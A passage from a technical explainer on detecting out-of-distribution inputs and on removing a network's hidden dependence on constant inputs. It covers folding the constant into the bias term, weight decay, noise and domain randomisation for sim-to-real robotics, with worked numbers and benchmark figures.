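2. For a new example, multiply the length of its residual by α. This is the logit of an imaginary extra class, "unfamiliar".
3. Apply softmax to all the logits. The probability of the extra class is the score.

Suppose α is 3. An ordinary example with logits of 6 and 2 and a residual of length 2 scores 0.50. An example with logits of 4 and 2 and a residual of length 3 scores 0.99. The developer chooses the alarm threshold from the scores of ordinary examples.

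It is important to examine the residual separately because an ordinary distance measure can miss it. According to *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026), a few high-variance directions dominate such distances, so small deviations in other directions look normal. *MaRS* (2026), which proposes a detector for medical images, found that unfamiliar images deviated more than ordinary ones, and that this increase was 1.64 times as large in the residual's low-variance directions as in its high-variance ones.

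Mahalanobis++ scales each list of activations to length 1 and measures its distance from the nearest class average. To compute this distance, it divides the deviation in each direction by the standard deviation of the training data in that direction. A deviation of 0.1 therefore counts as 10 where the standard deviation is 0.01, but as 0.1 where it is 1.

Benchmarks usually set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary images cause a false alarm, then report how many unfamiliar images the detector misses. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, compared 21 detectors on one strong image classifier:

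| Unfamiliar images | Best detector | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | ViM | 1.2% |
| NINCO, images checked for mislabelled examples | Mahalanobis++ | 16.9% |
| SSB hard | ViM | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k, objects easily confused with known classes | Mahalanobis++ | 65.0% |

The results also depend on the classifier. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that, with an older classifier, ViM missed about 25% of images very different from the training data and 71% of similar ones. On the industrial images of *ICONIC-444* (2026), ViM missed between almost none and 87% of images, depending on the type of image, the network and whether the network had first been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

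A false-alarm rate of 5% is high when real changes are rare. If 100 of 100,000 images are unfamiliar, a detector that misses 16.9% of them finds 83 and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. A change that affects every image is easier to notice because the alarm rate rises well above 5%.

Some developers try to improve a detector by fitting it to samples of unfamiliar data. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested this, scoring detectors on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, one fitted detector scored 94.5 on new samples from the unfamiliar dataset it was fitted to. When they fitted it to other unfamiliar datasets instead, it scored 74.7, below the 80.8 of a formula with no fitting. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Choosing a single number on a separate validation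 dataset did not cause this problem.

These benchmarks test unfamiliar objects rather than a constant input that starts to vary, so the error rates may not apply here. Also, if the network has a weight of zero on z, a change in z doesn't affect any later activation, and a detector that reads those activations can't detect the change. Alerts on the raw fields are therefore necessary even with a good detector.

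### Folding the constant into the bias term

Once we have found a constant input that shouldn't affect the output, we can remove the dependence without retraining. For each unit in the first layer:

1. Find the constant c as the network receives it, after preprocessing.
2. Add w × c to the bias term.
3. Set w to zero.
4. Run the old and new networks on the training data and check that their outputs agree, apart from rounding.
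5. Repeat the behavioural test and check that changing the input now has no effect.

In the running example, this replaces w = 3 and b = 1 with w = 0 and b = 10. If the constant is zero, it removes the frozen weight and leaves b unchanged.

We also have to choose how to remove dependence on a constant combination of inputs. Unit 1 in the weight audit had weights of 4 on the men's column and 6 on the women's. We can remove only the part along the unvarying direction, which subtracts 5 from both weights and adds 5 to the bias term. Or we can disconnect the women's column using the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, which leaves a weight of −2 on the men's column and adds 6 to the bias term. The table shows what the two columns and the added bias contribute to the unit's sum.

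| Boxes ticked | Original | Even removal | Women's column disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Women only | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Both | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Both versions pass the check on training data, but they treat a blank form differently. Removing the dependence evenly gives a blank form an output midway between those for a man and a woman. This seems the more sensible default, though no training example supports it. Like a projected attribution map, even removal keeps only the sensitivity that the data determine.

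If an input is only nearly constant, folding changes the outputs by w times each example's deviation from c. Step 4 shows whether this change is acceptable. Folding doesn't work for blank pixels in a convolutional network, because the network shares its weights across the picture.

Further training can undo the repair, because whenever gradient descent changes the effective bias, it will again store part of the change in w. Subtracting 3 from z before it enters the network prevents this by keeping w at zero.

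Folding a constant input into the bias can't fix other behavior that the training data left undetermined. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) make the same point about pruning, the removal of unneeded parts of a network. They describe a network trained only on the four corners of a square. It gives the right answers there but follows an unexpected pattern in between. Pruning can remove many of its redundant parts, but the smaller network is unlikely to do better on new points.

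### How the other remedies compare

The table compares folding with methods that act during training. The middle columns show what happens to a frozen weight on an input that is always 0, and to the weight of 3 on z.

| Remedy | Input always 0 | z always 3 | Needs retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding | Becomes 0 | Becomes 0 | No |
| Dropping the column | Weight removed | Weight removed | Yes |
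| Smaller starting weights | Starts and stays small | Still about 3 | Yes |
| Weight decay on weights and bias terms | Shrinks towards 0 | Still about 3 | Yes |
| Weight decay on weights only | Shrinks towards 0 | Shrinks towards 0, slowly | Yes |
| Random values of the input, same labels | Shrinks towards 0 | Shrinks towards 0 | Yes |

Smaller starting weights and weight decay don't reliably remove a disguised bias, but they are still useful precautions because they act on every unvarying direction at once, including ones that no audit has found. When the data are zero in those directions, the theorem of Melamed and colleagues bounds the remaining sensitivity.

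Dropping the column is the simplest choice before training. It's less attractive after training because developers have to train and test a new network, which will differ from the old one in other ways. It's also riskier when columns are only strongly correlated. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes, each keeping a different member of every group of closely related genetic variants. The models did about equally well on British people but varied far more on other people, and their rankings on the two groups were only weakly correlated (0.135).

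Varying the input during training works because the data then constrain w. If we add random noise with standard deviation s to z and keep the labels unchanged, the noise adds w²s² to the average squared error, so the best weight is now zero. With s = 1 and a step size of 0.1, w halves about every 75 steps, compared with every 6,900 steps under the weak weight decay in the earlier example.

*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) shows that noise in the directions the data don't cover can control the otherwise untrained weights if there are enough examples. But these weights may shrink slowly, and the noise can reduce accuracy, especially if the data lie on a curved surface, where a fixed noise direction no longer points purely away from the data.

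### Evidence from robots trained in simulation

Robotics provides the best-known evidence for varying a constant. A simulator's fixed properties, such as lighting, camera position and friction, differ from those in the real world. Domain randomisation changes these properties at random during training.

The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2017 vision system trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. Researchers later widened the random ranges as training progressed, and a robot hand trained this way could manipulate a real Rubik's Cube. But randomising the physics wasn't enough for a four-legged robot, whose developers first had to model the motors better and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

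*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared training with and without randomisation. Robots trained on clean simulated data often failed in changed simulations and in the real world. Varying the background, lighting, distracting objects, table height and camera position together worked best. Changing these in every frame instead of once per attempt also helped. For the background and camera position, it raised real-world success by roughly 3–8%.

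These results show that varying many fixed properties helps, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from removing any one hidden bias. They are consistent with the CoinRun result, where moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go to the coin. Mixing unrelated text into fine-tuning data works in the same way, by varying inputs that would otherwise be constant.

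Another advantage of a simulator over random noise is that it can update the labels. When it raises the table, it can also compute a movement that succeeds at the new height, so the robot learns how to adjust. Changing the background teaches the robot to ignore it. If we randomise z but keep the old labels, we can only teach the robot to ignore z, even when it should respond to z.

### When the input matters

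Folding, dropping the column and adding noise all give z a weight of zero, which is harmful if z affects the right answer. In the earlier braking example, a model with no weight on grip predicted the dry-road stopping distance on snow. That model would also look stable in a behavioural test.

If we know the effect from physics or another source, we can put it into the model instead of removing it. Let β be the known effect of raising z by 1. The repair then becomes

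new bias term = b + (w − β)c, new weight = β.

With w = 3, b = 1, c = 3 and β = −2, the new bias term is 16 and the new weight is −2. The unit now computes x − 2z + 16, and its training outputs don't change. Folding is the special case where β is zero. Epidemic modellers do something similar, according to D'Amour and colleagues. They use data on the course of infection in patients to estimate how long people stay infectious, and data on how often people meet to estimate the transmission rate.

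Without such knowledge, we need labelled examples with a different z. If we already know the rest of the rule and the label noise has standard deviation σ, we can shift z by δ and estimate its effect per unit from n examples with a standard error of about σ/(δ√n). When σ and δ are both 1, a sample of 25 gives a standard error of 0.2, which is small enough to distinguish effects of 3, 0 and −2. If z moves by only 0.1, the same precision takes 2,500 examples. These estimates assume that nothing else changed with z. A new hospital may bring new patients as well as a new scanner, and we can't separate their effects using the labels alone.

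Until those labels arrive, the model can abstain and pass the case to a person or a simpler rule whenever a formerly constant input has a new value. This works well for occasional changes. If the change is permanent, the model will abstain on every case until someone updates it, so a cautious default may be better. For example, a braking system that detects snow but has no data on it could assume the lowest plausible grip and keep enough distance to stop.
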